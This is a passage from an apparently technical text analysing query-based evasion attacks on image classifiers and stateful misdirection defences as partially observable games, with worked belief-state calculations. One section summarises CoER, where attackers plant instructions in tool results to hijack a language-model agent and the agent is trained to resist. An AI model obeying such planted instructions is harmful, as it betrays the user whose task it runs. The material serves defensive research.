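The convergence result covers an idealised version of the attack. Chen and colleagues prove it for the case where there are only two classes, the boundary is smooth and the attacker knows the true gradient, whose direction HopSkipJump has to estimate. A separate theorem shows that the average of these estimates approaches the right direction as the measurement queries move closer to the boundary, but a real attacker has only a finite batch of queries. The convergence proof also requires step sizes that shrink faster than 1/√t, where t is the iteration number, whereas the published algorithm starts each step search at exactly that rate. Chen and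 colleagues acknowledge that a targeted attack, which starts from an arbitrary image of the wanted class, may get trapped in a "bad local minimum", and all the experiments by Tsingenopoulos and colleagues use targeted attacks.

The second requirement is memory. The proof is that a rule without memory that misleads an attacker would also mislead a customer who sent the same image. This assumes that customers must keep getting correct answers, which the inequality does not require. Without that assumption, a system with no memory could satisfy the inequality by refusing everyone.

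Customers and attackers also rarely send identical queries. A customer might send the attacker's starting image, but a truthful answer only confirms a label the attacker already expects. Later queries are blends of two images with added noise, which few customers would submit. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues had to add noise to the benign queries in their experiments so that telling them apart from the attack queries would not be trivial.

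A better argument for memory is that a rule that always gives the same answer to the same input is just another classifier, however it uses the model's scores. If it refuses every image on which the top two classes nearly tie, for example, the boundary moves a little and HopSkipJump can follow it as before. To disrupt the search itself, the defender has to make the answers depend on past queries or on chance. Random answers need no memory, but the attacker can average them out by sending more queries, and customers whose inputs lie near the boundary get some wrong labels.

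This supports a weaker claim than Proposition III.1: if misclassified inputs exist within the threshold and the attack can reach them within its query budget, fixed answers will not stop it. The workshop version by Tsingenopoulos and colleagues is closer to this weaker claim, since it requires the two capabilities only "to fully defend" a model. Hardening can still be enough for an operator who accepts partial protection.

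### Proposition III.2: attacks that do not adapt

Proposition III.2 states that an attack with a fixed policy ends farther from the original, on average, with an active defence than without one. This is a reason to install a defence, but it does not show that an attacker gains by adapting. Showing that would require comparing an adaptive attack with a fixed one against the same defence. An adaptive attacker might also do worse with a defence present, and might do no better than the fixed attacker.

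The proof treats the two attacks separately. For BAGS, it relies on the length of the step towards the original image, which it gives as (1.3 − min(λ, 1)) · c, where c is a constant and λ is the share of recent queries that were "adversarial". The proof requires misdirection to shorten this step. But if "adversarial" means that the model returned the wanted label, misdirection would lengthen the step, because it hides some successes and so lowers λ. For example, if λ fell from 0.5 to 0.3, the step would grow from 0.8c to 1.0c.

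The direction is right if λ counts failures. Misdirected queries look like failures to the attacker, so λ rises from 0.5 to 0.7 and the step shrinks from 0.8c to 0.6c. This reading also agrees with Brunner and colleagues' description of their attack, in which steps shrink as failures accumulate and return to full length after a success or 50 failures in a row. The mistake is therefore probably in the definition of λ.

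Even so, a shorter step is not always worse. Brunner and colleagues cut the initial step towards the original from 1% of the remaining distance to 0.2%, because more candidates then succeeded and the attack got stuck less often. Misdirection more clearly harms the attack when the defence hides a success, because the attacker then discards a real improvement.

The proof for HopSkipJump covers the extreme case in which the defence flags every measurement query. All the answers are then "no", and the estimated direction is an average of random vectors of length one. This average shrinks towards zero as the batch grows, and its length is about 0.1 with 100 queries. The proof multiplies it by the step size, which implies that the attack halts. But the published algorithm rescales the estimate to length one before taking the step, so when nearly all the answers are false, the attacker tries a full-sized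 step in an almost random direction. If all the answers are the same, the published formula gives no direction, because it first subtracts the average answer from each one. The attack still suffers, but from a poor or missing direction rather than from the shrinking steps described in the proof.

Suppose the defence detects only some of the attack, flagging each measurement query independently with probability η, regardless of its direction from the current point, and giving false answers to the flagged queries. These answers carry no information about direction, so the attacker's estimate is noisier but still points the right way on average. For the same accuracy at the boundary, the attacker needs about (1 + η)/(1 − η) times as many queries, which is 3 times as many at η = 0.5 and 19 times at η = 0.9. An attacker with a fixed batch size gets a less accurate estimate, but one who notices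 the noise can recover the accuracy by enlarging the batch. The calculation fails if the defence flags whole batches together, as a similarity filter might, because more queries of the same kind would then add no information.

Adaptation should also help in general, because an attacker who is free to choose any policy can keep the old one, so the best available policy is never worse. How much better it is depends on the defence. Following a stationary policy, meaning one that stays the same over time, does not always make a player in a two-player zero-sum game exploitable, although Tsingenopoulos and colleagues say it does. In matching pennies, for example, the equilibrium policy is stationary and cannot be exploited. A fixed defence is exploitable if it has a weakness, but not simply because it is fixed.

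### Proposition III.3: learning to avoid detection

Proposition III.3 concerns an attacker who learns against a fixed defence. Let αₜ = 1 if the defence flags query t and 0 otherwise. The attacker's reward for a session is the number of unflagged queries, Σ(1 − αₜ). According to the proposition, following the gradient of the expected reward leads to the optimal evasive policy.

The method is policy gradient, a standard form of reinforcement learning. The attacker's policy has adjustable settings θ and chooses its actions at random with probabilities that depend on θ. After N sessions, the estimate of the gradient is

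(1/N) Σ r(τᵢ) ∇ log π_θ(τᵢ),

where τᵢ is the record of session i, r(τᵢ) its reward and π_θ(τᵢ) the probability of the attacker's choices in it. The attacker moves θ a little in this direction, so choices from well-rewarded sessions become more likely, and repeats the process. The formula contains no derivative of the classifier or the defence. This part of the argument is sound, and it means that hiding a model's weights does not prevent an attacker from improving by gradient methods.

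The weakness is that the attacker's reward does not include the distance to the original image, so a sender who submits varied holiday photographs without attacking anything could earn the maximum. In the workshop version, the reward is instead 1 for a successful attack and 0 for a failed one. This is a better goal, but the attacker cannot learn from it until at least one session succeeds. Most of the attack rewards that Tsingenopoulos and colleagues tried in practice do use distance. One of them rewards the attacker at the end of a session according to the share of the initial gap that the attack has closed.

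Under misdirection, the attacker also cannot observe this reward. An evaluator who runs both sides can read αₜ from the defence's log, but a real attacker would have to infer it.

Finally, gradient ascent does not always find the best policy. With suitable step sizes, it is usually guaranteed only to converge to a point where small changes to θ bring no further gain, and there may be much better settings elsewhere. The proof moves from the fact that the reward is highest when the defence flags nothing to the conclusion that the learned policy must reach this maximum. This repeats the mistake in Proposition III.1 of treating a stationary point as the best outcome. An evaluator therefore can't take a trained attack's failure as proof that the defence is strong, because the training may have got stuck at a poor policy.

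### Corollary III.4: learning to detect

Corollary III.4 swaps the roles, so the attacker's policy is fixed and the defence learns. The defence's reward is the number of attack queries it flags, Σαₜ. Policy gradient should then lead to the optimal defence, by the argument of Proposition III.3.

Training a defence against one fixed attacker produces, at most, a best response to that attacker. If the attacker sends only tight clusters of queries, a defence that detects only tight clusters can score perfectly and still miss an attacker who spreads queries out. Holding up against every attacker is a stronger requirement, which equilibrium theory addresses. The learned defence may also fall short of a best response, because training can get stuck in a local optimum for either player.

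A more basic flaw is that the rewards, as stated in Proposition III.3 and Corollary III.4, ignore benign queries. A defender can therefore earn the maximum reward against any attacker by flagging every query, which makes the service useless to its customers. The experiments avoid this by penalising wrong answers to benign queries and rewarding correct ones, with a larger reward for correct answers when the defence intervenes over a smaller region.

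### What remains of the case for a game

The four results do not prove that defending a classifier requires a game model, but an argument from incentives still supports using one and needs fewer assumptions. If attacks of realistic length still succeed against a hardened model, its operator has a reason to use a stateful defence, because fixed answers leave a boundary that the attacker can follow. An attacker who meets such a defence has a reason to retune, because they can return to the old settings if they find nothing better. The operator then has the same reason to respond. When both sides are able and motivated to keep changing, a single-player model's answer holds only until the other side changes.

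The case for a game model is weak for a service whose hardened model keeps attacks outside the threshold at any budget an attacker could afford, and strong for one that attackers can probe cheaply for months. A game for the second kind of service needs better payoffs than those in the propositions. The attacker's payoff has to depend on how close the final image comes to the original, and the defender's has to include the harm of misleading ordinary users.

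## Writing an attack and its defence down as a game

An evaluator who settles on a game model still has to choose its players, states, observations, actions and rewards, and a poor choice can decide the result before training starts. Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues (2023), in *The Adaptive Arms Race*, work through these choices for query attacks. Their Adversarial Markov Game is a TT-POMG with an attacker, a defender and benign queries as chance moves. They write it as

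⟨i, S, O, A, τ, r, γ⟩.

The players, indexed by i, are the defender and the attacker. S is the set of full states, O contains each player's partial observations and A contains each player's actions. The transition probability τ(s, aⁱ, s′) is the chance of moving to state s′ after player i takes action aⁱ in state s. Each player has its own reward function rⁱ and discount factor γⁱ, with 0 ≤ γⁱ < 1.

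The tuple lacks a turn function, a rule that generates the observations, an initial state distribution and, for games of fixed length, a horizon, all of which a full TT-POMG needs. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Partially Observable Markov Games* (2022) includes the episode length, the initial state distribution and an observation rule in its tuple for games with simultaneous moves. Anyone rebuilding the game has to collect much of the missing information from Tsingenopoulos and colleagues' description of their experiments.

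The tuple defines the reward as a function of observations and actions, but the accompanying text describes it as the reward for an action in a state. The tuple should be corrected to match the text, because a customer and an attacker can send the same image and so give the defender the same observation. Misdirecting the customer should lower the defender's reward and misdirecting the attacker should raise it, but a function of observations and actions would give the same reward in both cases.

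### Players, chance and turns

A session starts with a query from the attacker. After the defender answers, the next query comes from the attacker with probability p and from a benign user otherwise. The main experiments all use p = 0.5. Benign users' queries are chance moves because these users have no goal in the game and don't react to the answers. If they were likely to resend a photograph after a strange answer, the modeller would have to let the chance moves depend on earlier answers.

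In the session game, chance chose the sender once, and the defender could gather evidence about them over ten queries. Here chance chooses the sender before every query, because Tsingenopoulos and colleagues do not link queries to accounts or addresses. The defender can therefore use evidence about one query to judge another only if the two look alike. An operator with reliable customer accounts would do better to model the sender as drawn once per session, which makes the game easier for the defender.

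The value of p matters as much as the quality of the defender's signal. Suppose, as in the session game, that an attacker's close query looks similar to earlier ones with probability 0.8 and a benign query with probability 0.1. At p = 0.5, a similar-looking query comes from the attacker with probability 0.89. At p = 0.001, that probability is below 0.01, and a defence that misdirected every similar-looking query would mislead about 125 customers for every attack query it caught.

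Tsingenopoulos and colleagues tested their trained defences with no attack present. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, accuracy on benign queries fell by 0.4 to 1.1 percentage points. They suggest retraining the defence where the base rate of attacks differs from the rate in training.

The players also move at different paces. A HopSkipJump attacker chooses settings once per iteration, and the algorithm then sends a batch of queries with those settings. At the default batch sizes, the measurement queries of 17 iterations use nearly all of a 5,000-query budget. The attacker therefore makes fewer than 20 decisions in a session, while the defender makes about 10,000, half of them for benign users. Neither player knows the result of a move until the other has responded, so the team built its own training environments to hold back each player's experience until then.

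### Hidden state and observations

The state has to contain everything that affects what happens next. For the attacker, this means the original and starting images, the best candidate so far, the number of queries sent, the current settings and the stage the algorithm has reached. For the defender, it means the memory, which here consists of two queues, one for flagged queries and one for the rest. The state must also include the current query, its sender and, for a benign query, the correct label, because the defender's reward depends on them. The classifier's weights never change, so they can be built into the transition probabilities.

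The defender observes the content of each query, and the attacker observes the returned labels without knowing whether a defence is running. In the published game, a policy πⁱ(Aⁱ | Oⁱ) uses only the current observation, but a policy in a general TT-POMG can use the player's whole history. A defender who saw only the current image would have no memory, so the observation has to include a summary of the past. The BAGS attacker gets eight numbers, such as the number of queries so far and the remaining distance to the original. The defender gets learned features that compare the new query with recent flagged ones. These summaries usually omit part of the history, so a player who relies on one no longer has perfect recall.

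The defender returns a false label instead of refusing to answer, because a refusal would reveal that it had intervened. The modeller must therefore specify exactly which false label it returns. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues say that the defender returns the model's second most probable class, but also that a flagged query receives "a non-adversarial decision", meaning any label except the one the attacker wants. The two rules agree when the model predicts the wanted label. Just across the decision boundary, however, the model predicts another class and the wanted label comes second, so returning the second class tells the attacker that the query succeeded when it failed.

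The difference matters most when detection is good. If HopSkipJump's flagged measurement queries always receive a "no", perfect detection leaves the attacker no information about direction. If they instead receive the opposite of the true answer, and the defence flags each query independently with probability η, the attacker's estimate is multiplied on average by 1 − 2η. The average estimate is therefore zero at η = 0.5, but at η = 1 every answer is reversed, which is as informative as the truth. Returning the second class is still more realistic, because a defender who sees only queries does not know which label the attacker wants. That label is available in a simulator, so either rule could be applied there.

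### Actions

The defender's action is a radius between 0 and 1. A neural network places each query in a space where similar images lie close together, even after rotation or added noise. The radius defines a region in that space around the most recently flagged query. If a new query falls inside it, the defender misdirects, and the query becomes the new centre.

The defender sees the query before it chooses a radius, so its choice only decides whether the query is flagged. Any radius larger than the query's distance from the centre flags it, and any smaller one lets it through. A binary action would give the defender the same power over the answer, but a radius also lets the designer write a reward that penalises intervening over a large region.

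The moving centre complicates the model. The initial state has to include a centre before the defence has flagged anything, and a stated initial distribution would specify how that centre is chosen. A false alarm also moves the region onto a customer's query, so the next customer with a similar photograph is more likely to get a wrong answer.

The team lets the attacker tune an existing attack, with four settings for BAGS and three for HopSkipJump. Choosing the next image directly would be the natural action, but it would mean choosing thousands of pixel values at every query. The settings control things such as step length and the number of measurement queries. When the attacker could not beat a defence with these settings alone, the team added others for transformations that alter an image while ideally preserving its label.

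This makes learning feasible, but the best policy in the game is only the best way to tune one attack, and an attacker with a different algorithm may do better. The attack success rate found in the game is therefore a lower bound on what an unrestricted attacker could achieve. Adding the transformations enlarges the attacker's action set, so results with and without them come from different games.

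### Rewards and discounts

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues mostly reward the attacker for reducing distance. One of their reward functions for the defender gives h − z for an attack query, where h is the radius of the region and z is the query's distance from its centre. For a benign query, it gives 1 − h if the answer is correct and −1 if it is wrong.

These numbers imply how sure the defender should be before it misdirects. Suppose it believes that a query at distance z comes from an attacker with probability q, and that a truthful answer would be correct for a customer and a false one wrong. Flagging the query with the largest radius, h = 1, earns on average

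q(1 − z) − (1 − q).

If q is above one half, the best the defender can do without flagging is to set the radius equal to z, which earns (1 − q)(1 − z). Flagging is better when

q > (2 − z) / (3 − 2z).

The defender should therefore be more than two-thirds sure of an attack before misleading the sender of a query at the centre of the region, and more than three-quarters sure at z = 0.5. This calculation counts only the immediate reward. Including the value of disrupting the rest of the attack would probably lower the threshold. An operator who considers a misled customer ten times as bad as a missed attack query should change the rewards before training, because more training with the current rewards would only fit the defence to the wrong threshold.

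The benign reward also penalises the defender for the classifier's mistakes. The normally trained CIFAR-10 model misclassifies about one benign query in twelve, and the defender then loses 1 for answering truthfully. Comparing the returned label with the model's prediction, rather than with the correct label, would remove this noise.

The more decisions an attacker makes in a session, the more discounting shrinks a reward at the end. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, that reward keeps about 85% of its value for an attacker who makes 17 decisions, but only 0.004% for one who makes 1,000. A single final reward can therefore work for an attacker who moves once per batch, but one who moves at every query needs rewards along the way, or a fixed horizon with γ = 1. The team searched discount factors between 0.85 and 0.99.

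### Whether the game is zero-sum

The theoretical rewards count unflagged queries for the attacker and flagged ones for the defender, so they add up to T, the number of attack queries. If T is fixed, subtracting T/2 from each player's total makes the game zero-sum without changing either player's incentives. If the attacker can stop early, T depends on how the game is played, so the sum is no longer constant. The workshop paper by Tsingenopoulos and colleagues avoids this problem by rewarding only success or failure, so the total is always 1. With discounting, both players would also need the same discount factor.

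The attacker's and defender's training rewards do not have a constant sum. Two sessions can differ only in how the defender answers one benign query. The defender earns 0.8 if it answers correctly with a radius of 0.2, and loses 1 if it misdirects the customer. The attacker ends at the same distance from the original and earns the same reward in both sessions, so the total rewards differ by 1.8.

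A varying sum isn't always a problem, because adding to one player's payoff an amount that depends only on the other player's policy leaves every best response unchanged. If the attack rewards were exact opposites and the harm to customers depended only on the defender's policy, an analyst could add that harm to the attacker's payoff and get a zero-sum game with the same equilibria. In the Adversarial Markov Game, the harm also depends on the attacker, because the flagged region is centred on the latest flagged query and the attacker's queries therefore help determine which customers the defence misleads. The fall in benign accuracy when the attack queries disappeared fits this explanation.

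Several useful results may fail when the game is not zero-sum. In a finite two-player zero-sum game with perfect recall, all equilibria have the same value, and a defender who plays its part of any equilibrium is guaranteed at least that value against every attacker. A general-sum game may not have such a value, which leaves no baseline for exploitability, the measure of an opponent's gain beyond that value.

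Some learning and planning methods also rely on the property, including the one in *Model-Free Learning for Two-Player Zero-Sum Partially Observable Markov Games with Perfect Recall* (2021). *Abstracting Imperfect Information Away from Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* proves that certain equilibria, which can come arbitrarily close to Nash equilibria, can be found as if the game had no hidden information, but only for two-player zero-sum games. For general-sum games with hidden information, *Sample-Efficient Learning of Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* (2022) uses a weaker solution in which a shared signal can coordinate the players' choices, but an operator cannot expect an attacker to follow such a signal.

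The evaluator can restore the zero-sum property by setting the attacker's reward to minus the defender's, so that the attacker also gains when customers are misled. An equilibrium defence then has a guarantee against every attacker the model allows, including a saboteur, but the guarantee is pessimistic if the attacker only wants a misclassified image. Best responses don't need this change, because the opponent's rewards don't matter when its strategy is fixed.

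### A second instance: instructions planted in tool results

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *CoER*, use the same kind of game for a different contest. A language model carries out a user's task by calling tools, such as an email account or an online shop. The attacker plants instructions in the text that the tools return, a technique known as indirect prompt injection. For each configuration of task, attack goal and tools, the game is

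⟨S, A_D, A_A, P, Ω_D, Ω_A, R_D, R_A, H⟩,

where D is the defender and A the attacker. This tuple includes the observation functions Ω and the horizon H. The state records whose turn it is, and the configuration fixes the initial state of the tools, so little remains implicit.

| | Adversarial Markov Game | CoER |
|---|---|---|
| Defender | Controls the answers of a frozen classifier | Language model that carries out a user's task |
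| Attacker's move | Settings of an existing attack | Text planted in a tool result |
| Turns | Defender moves at every query, attacker sometimes once per batch | Attacker moves when the defender's work reaches a prepared place, at most once for each |
| Attacker observes | Labels, some of them false | Defender's public actions, own earlier attempts, and whether the goal is still unmet |
| Benign use | Separate queries drawn by chance | The user's task, in the same session as the attack |
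| Attacker's reward | Mostly for reducing distance | 1 for success, 0.05 for a failed attack in valid format |
| Defender's reward | For catching attack queries and answering benign ones correctly | 1 for a safely completed task, −0.2 for an uncompleted one, −1 if the attack succeeds |

Both games have uneven turns, hidden information and a penalty for failing legitimate users. In CoER, too, that penalty makes the game general-sum. The players' rewards add up to 0 when an attack succeeds. When a correctly formatted attack fails, they add up to 1.05 if the defender completes the task and −0.15 if it doesn't. A defender that refuses all work gets −0.2, which is better than being compromised but much worse than doing the work.

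The attacker's observations differ more. In CoER, the attacker learns whether its earlier attempts worked, which is information that misdirection is meant to withhold. Zhang and colleagues measured the value of feedback by running a trained attacker against the untrained defender, with at most three injections per task. The attack succeeded in 38.75% of 1,187 cases when the attacker had full feedback, and in 29.57% when it had no record of the defender's actions or its own earlier attempts.

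The team trains the defence in three stages. It first trains the attacker on examples of successful attacks. Both sides then train by reinforcement learning against current and older versions of each other. Finally, the team uses attackers from the second stage to challenge stronger language models, and trains the defender on the runs in which those models completed the task safely.

The test covers seven task domains, and its main part has 1,187 cases in which a frozen attacker adapts its text during the task. Averaged over three evaluation runs, attack success fell from 41.31% for the untrained model, Qwen3.5-9B, to 0.22% for the final defender. The share of tasks completed safely rose from 39.60% to 76.24%. Success on tasks without attacks did not fall; it was 77.92% before and 80.47% after.

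Most of the fall in attack success came from the last stage. After reinforcement learning alone, attacks still succeeded 25.78% of the time. The game also contributed to the last stage by producing the attackers used to collect the demonstrations. In a separate comparison that started from the same defender, attacks succeeded 9.01% of the time with demonstrations collected under fixed attacks and 0.25% of the time with demonstrations collected under the trained attackers.

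The near-zero figure was measured against an attacker that came from the same training process as the defender and shared its base model, and the results describe a single training run. With eight attempts by four retained attackers, at least one attack succeeded in 4.97% of cases. On an external benchmark, AgentLAB, where OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote the attacks, the attack success rate fell from 37.4% to 14.1%. The team also froze the final defender and kept training an attacker against it, but that attacker never succeeded in more than 0.59% of the runs that reached a place for an injection. This is encouraging, though the attacker had few successes to learn from.

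### A checklist of modelling errors

In *SoK*, McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) looked for 11 methodological pitfalls in 66 papers that apply deep reinforcement learning to security, and found an average of 5.8 per paper. In 40 of the papers, the learner lacked some relevant information and the model did not fully account for this. The review excluded systems with several learning agents, but its tests are also useful for a game in which one side trains at a time.

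- If the turn order in training differs from the order in use, a good score can collapse. In a network-defence simulation where 0 is the best possible score, McFadden and colleagues trained a defender to move before the attacker. It scored −17.2 in that order and −72.7 when the attacker moved first. Training with a random order reduced the gap, with scores of −19.9 and −28.4.
- If the model credits a reward to the wrong move, the same action in the same situation earns erratic rewards. *PettingZoo* describes a pursuit game in which the targets moved at random after the pursuers had surrounded them but before the program checked for captures. Swapping two lines of code raised the expected reward of a learned policy by up to 22%.
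- If the state leaves out something that matters, such as the defence's queue, learning is unstable and the same state and action lead to different results depending on what came before. Adding recent history to the input should then improve the score.
- If one observation covers situations that need different actions, results vary widely between training runs. McFadden and colleagues separated such merged features in a tool that searches for web vulnerabilities. The average share it found over 20 runs rose from 75.2% to 85.3%, although the confidence intervals overlap.
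- If an observation leaks the sender's identity, the defender detects nearly every attack early in training and fails once the clue is gone. A telltale lack of noise in benign images can be enough.
- If misleading customers costs nothing, the radius grows towards its maximum, and attack success and benign accuracy fall together.
- If the attacker's reward ignores distance, the defence flags few queries but the attack makes no progress. On CIFAR-10, the distance would stay near its starting average of 20.01.
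- If the only reward comes too late for the discount factor, the attacker's choices remain close to random throughout training. Rewards for intermediate progress should produce an early improvement.
- If attacks are far more common in training than in use, the defence misleads too many customers when the evaluator lowers p without retraining.
- If the opponent never varies, the trained policy may fail against a new one. In the same network simulation, a defender trained against an attacker that headed straight for the critical server scored −19.0 against it and −104.1 against one that tried to compromise the whole network.
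- If the available actions are powerful in themselves, a policy that chooses among them at random scores almost as well as the trained one. McFadden and colleagues found a strong random baseline in an experiment on disguising malware, so an evaluator should run one before crediting an attack's success to learning.

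## Reducing the game to a belief-state Markov decision process

Once the other players' policies are fixed, the remaining player in a TT-POMG faces a POMDP, and an optimal policy for that POMDP is a best response to the fixed policies. An evaluator can use this to find the strongest attack on a particular filter, or the best filter against a particular attack. The POMDP becomes an ordinary MDP when the player's belief state, a probability distribution over everything the player cannot see, replaces the hidden state.

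### The procedure

Call the remaining player i.

1. **Fix the other policies.** Choose a policy πⱼ for every other player j. The policy may randomise and may use everything j has seen and done, but it must not depend on which policy i ends up choosing.
2. **Enlarge the hidden state.** If πⱼ uses j's private record hⱼ of past observations and actions, j's next move depends on hⱼ as well as on the game's state s. The hidden state then becomes x = (s, h), where h contains the records of all the other players. If their policies use only part of a record, such as the latest hundred queries, only that part has to go in.
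3. **Fold the other players' moves into the transition probabilities.** When player j is to move, play passes to x′ = (s′, h′) and shows player i the observation o with probability

   T(x′, o | x) = Σ πⱼ(c | hⱼ) P(s′ | s, c),

   where the sum runs over the moves c that produce the records h′ and the observation o. Player i can only wait during such a step. When player i moves, its own action a takes the place of c, which gives T(x′, o | x, a). Averaging i's rewards over the other players' moves in the same way gives r(x, a). The initial distribution is μ with empty records. An analyst who prefers to start at i's first turn has to fold any earlier moves into this distribution too.
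4. **Write the belief update.** If player i holds the belief b, takes action a and observes o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief

   b′(x′) = Σ b(x) T(x′, o | x, a) / Pr(o | b, a).

   The sum runs over x, and Pr(o | b, a) is the total of the numerator over all x′, so the new probabilities add up to 1.
5. **Write the Bellman equation over beliefs.**

   V(b) = max over a of { Σ b(x) r(x, a) + γ Σ Pr(o | b, a) V(b′) }.

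The first sum runs over hidden states and the second over observations. In a game with a finite horizon, V also depends on the number of steps left, and γ can be 1.

Leaving out the private records can make the model's predictions wrong. Suppose the attacker in the session game tosses a coin before the session and then sends either only close queries or only spread ones. Any single query from this attacker looks similar to earlier ones with probability 0.45, just as if the attacker tossed a new coin each time. But a first query that looks similar is evidence about the toss. It raises the probability of a "close" attacker from 0.25 to 0.727, and leaves 0.091 for a "spread" attacker and 0.182 for a benign user. The next query then looks similar with probability

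0.727 × 0.8 + 0.091 × 0.1 + 0.182 × 0.1 = 0.609.

A model that left the toss out of the hidden state would give 0.386.

*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) goes further and includes a complete model of the other player in the hidden state: its record, its rule for choosing actions and how it receives observations. The player can then learn during play what sort of opponent it faces. If the analyst instead treats the opponent as constant noise in the transitions, the player cannot revise its view of the opponent, which matters more in longer games.

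The problem is smaller when opponents have short memories. Zhu and Lin (2025), in *Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games*, study games in which everyone sees the state and past moves. If the opponents use only the last K steps, the enlarged state needs only those K steps, and some best response uses no more memory than that. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) contains a similar result, in which the best response is also optimal among strategies with any length of memory. A filter that stores its latest hundred queries has a short memory, but the attacker cannot see the stored queries that came from other people, so the attacker still needs a belief about them.

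The result fails if the opponent is drawn at random from several types, even if each type has a short memory. Early moves remain evidence about the type, so the best response may need more than any fixed number of past steps. Zhu and Lin show that this best response is hard to compute. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) points out that, with perfect recall, a single policy that randomises move by move can replace the random draw. The two findings are compatible because the replacement policy may depend on the whole history.

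### Why the solution is a best response

The proof first shows that every policy of player i has the same value in the game and in the POMDP. A policy has the same form in both, because it assigns action probabilities to each record of i's own observations and actions. In the game, the probability of any complete course of play is the product of the initial probability, the probabilities of chance events, the probabilities that the other players' policies assign to their moves, and the probabilities that i's policy assigns to i's moves. The probability in the POMDP is the product of the same factors, with the other players' moves counted as chance events. Since the rewards are also the same, the policy has the same expected total reward in both. A policy that is optimal in the POMDP therefore does as well as possible against the other players' fixed policies, which makes it a best response.

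Player i loses nothing by remembering only its belief. At the last step, the expected reward for action a is Σ b(x) r(x, a), which depends on i's record only through b. One step earlier, b also determines how likely each observation is after each action and what belief it leads to. Two records with the same belief therefore have the same best value. The same argument applies to every earlier step. Without a horizon, the discount factor makes rewards in the distant future negligible, so the solutions for increasingly long finite games converge to the infinite one. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) credits this result about beliefs to a 1965 paper by Åström.

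The Bellman equation picks a single best action at each belief, so there is always a best response that does not randomise. Randomising can protect a player against an opponent who might exploit a predictable policy, but a fixed opponent does not adapt to the player's policy.

The game is equivalent to a decision process only once the opponents are fixed, because otherwise there is no single set of transition probabilities. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues write that a TT-POMG "can be transformed into an equivalent belief state MDP", and add this condition in the paragraphs that follow. Garrido-Merchán treats the claim that a learner among other agents faces an MDP as exact when the others are frozen, and as only an analogy when they are learning too.

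An opponent that learns by a known rule still counts as fixed, as long as the model covers all the sessions in which it learns and the hidden state includes what it has learned so far, but an opponent that studies the finished policy before choosing a reply does not count as fixed.

### The session game with two queries

We can solve the session game by hand if it has only two queries. Suppose the attacker always plays "close". An attack succeeds only if both answers are truthful, and the defender then incurs a loss of 4. Each misdirected benign query adds a loss of 1. The defender minimises the expected undiscounted loss, so the Bellman equation takes a minimum instead of a maximum.

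This attacker uses no memory, and the defender knows its own answers, so the only hidden fact is the sender's type. Let b be the defender's belief that the sender is an attacker. It starts at 0.5. If the first query looks similar, the belief becomes

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.40 / 0.45 = 0.889.

If it does not look similar, the belief becomes

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.10 / 0.55 = 0.182.

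The calculation starts with the second answer and works backwards. If the defender misdirected the first query, the attack has failed, and a truthful second answer adds no loss. If the first answer was truthful, a second truthful answer has an expected loss of 4b, compared with 1 − b for misdirecting. The defender should therefore misdirect when 1 − b < 4b, or b > 0.2. The table gives the losses for each pair of signals.

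| Signals from the two queries | Probability | Belief in an attack | Cost of a truthful answer | Cost of misdirecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both similar | 0.325 | 0.985 | 3.938 | 0.015 |
| Only the first similar | 0.125 | 0.640 | 2.560 | 0.360 |
| Only the second similar | 0.125 | 0.640 | 2.560 | 0.360 |
| Neither similar | 0.425 | 0.047 | 0.188 | 0.953 |

Now take the first answer, and suppose the first query did not look similar. Misdirecting at once costs 1 − 0.182 = 0.818. If the defender waits, the second query looks similar with probability 0.182 × 0.8 + 0.818 × 0.1 = 0.227. The defender then misdirects, at a cost of 0.360. Otherwise it answers truthfully, at a cost of 0.188. Waiting therefore costs

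0.227 × 0.360 + 0.773 × 0.188 = 0.227.

(The cost equals the probability of a similar second query only by coincidence.)

If the first query did look similar, misdirecting at once and waiting have the same expected loss, 1 − 0.889 = 0.111. If the defender waits, the belief will stay above 0.2 whatever the second signal is, so the defender will misdirect the second query. Either way, the defender misleads a benign user exactly once.

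It is therefore optimal to answer the first query truthfully and to misdirect the second unless neither looked similar. The expected cost is

0.45 × 0.111 + 0.55 × 0.227 = 0.175.

Direct calculation confirms this. The attack succeeds in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of attack sessions, which contributes 0.5 × 0.04 × 4 = 0.08. The defence misleads a benign user in 1 − 0.9² = 19% of benign sessions, which contributes 0.5 × 0.19 = 0.095.

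Always answering truthfully would give a loss of 2. Misdirecting every similar-looking query, without remembering earlier signals or answers, would give a loss of 0.18, slightly more than the optimum, because the defender would sometimes mislead the same benign user twice. The solution also depends on the initial distribution. If only one session in a thousand were an attack, two similar-looking queries would raise the belief that the session is an attack to 0.060, and the best policy would never misdirect.

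The cost of 0.175 is guaranteed only against an attacker who always plays "close". An attacker who always plays "spread" beats the same defence in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of attack sessions, and the defender's expected cost rises to

0.5 × 0.81 × 4 + 0.095 = 1.715.

The evaluator can find this attack by fixing the defence and running the reduction from the attacker's side. The hidden state must then include the first signal, because the defender's second answer depends on that signal, which the attacker cannot see.

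Using beliefs instead of full histories shrinks the problem more in longer sessions. Against the "close" attacker, a query that looks similar multiplies the odds of an attack by 0.8/0.1 = 8, and any other query multiplies them by 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22. The order of these signals doesn't affect the resulting odds, so in the ten-query game the defender only needs to know how many queries have arrived, how many looked similar and how many it has answered truthfully. There are 440 such combinations, compared with the 699,050 records that a policy based on full histories must cover.

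### A poker game with few beliefs

*Best-response play in partially observable card games* (Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis, 2005) makes this reduction for a small poker game. A dealer and a gambler each put one coin in the pot, keep one coin to bet with, and receive one card from a deck numbered 1 to 8. The gambler bets or passes. If the gambler bets, the dealer calls or folds. If the gambler passes, the dealer can bet, and the gambler then has to call or fold. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

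To find the gambler's best response, the team fixed the dealer's policy and built it into the transition probabilities. The gambler observes its own card first and the dealer's action later. Its belief assigns a probability to each of the seven cards the dealer might hold. When the dealer bets, these probabilities change according to how often the dealer bets with each card.

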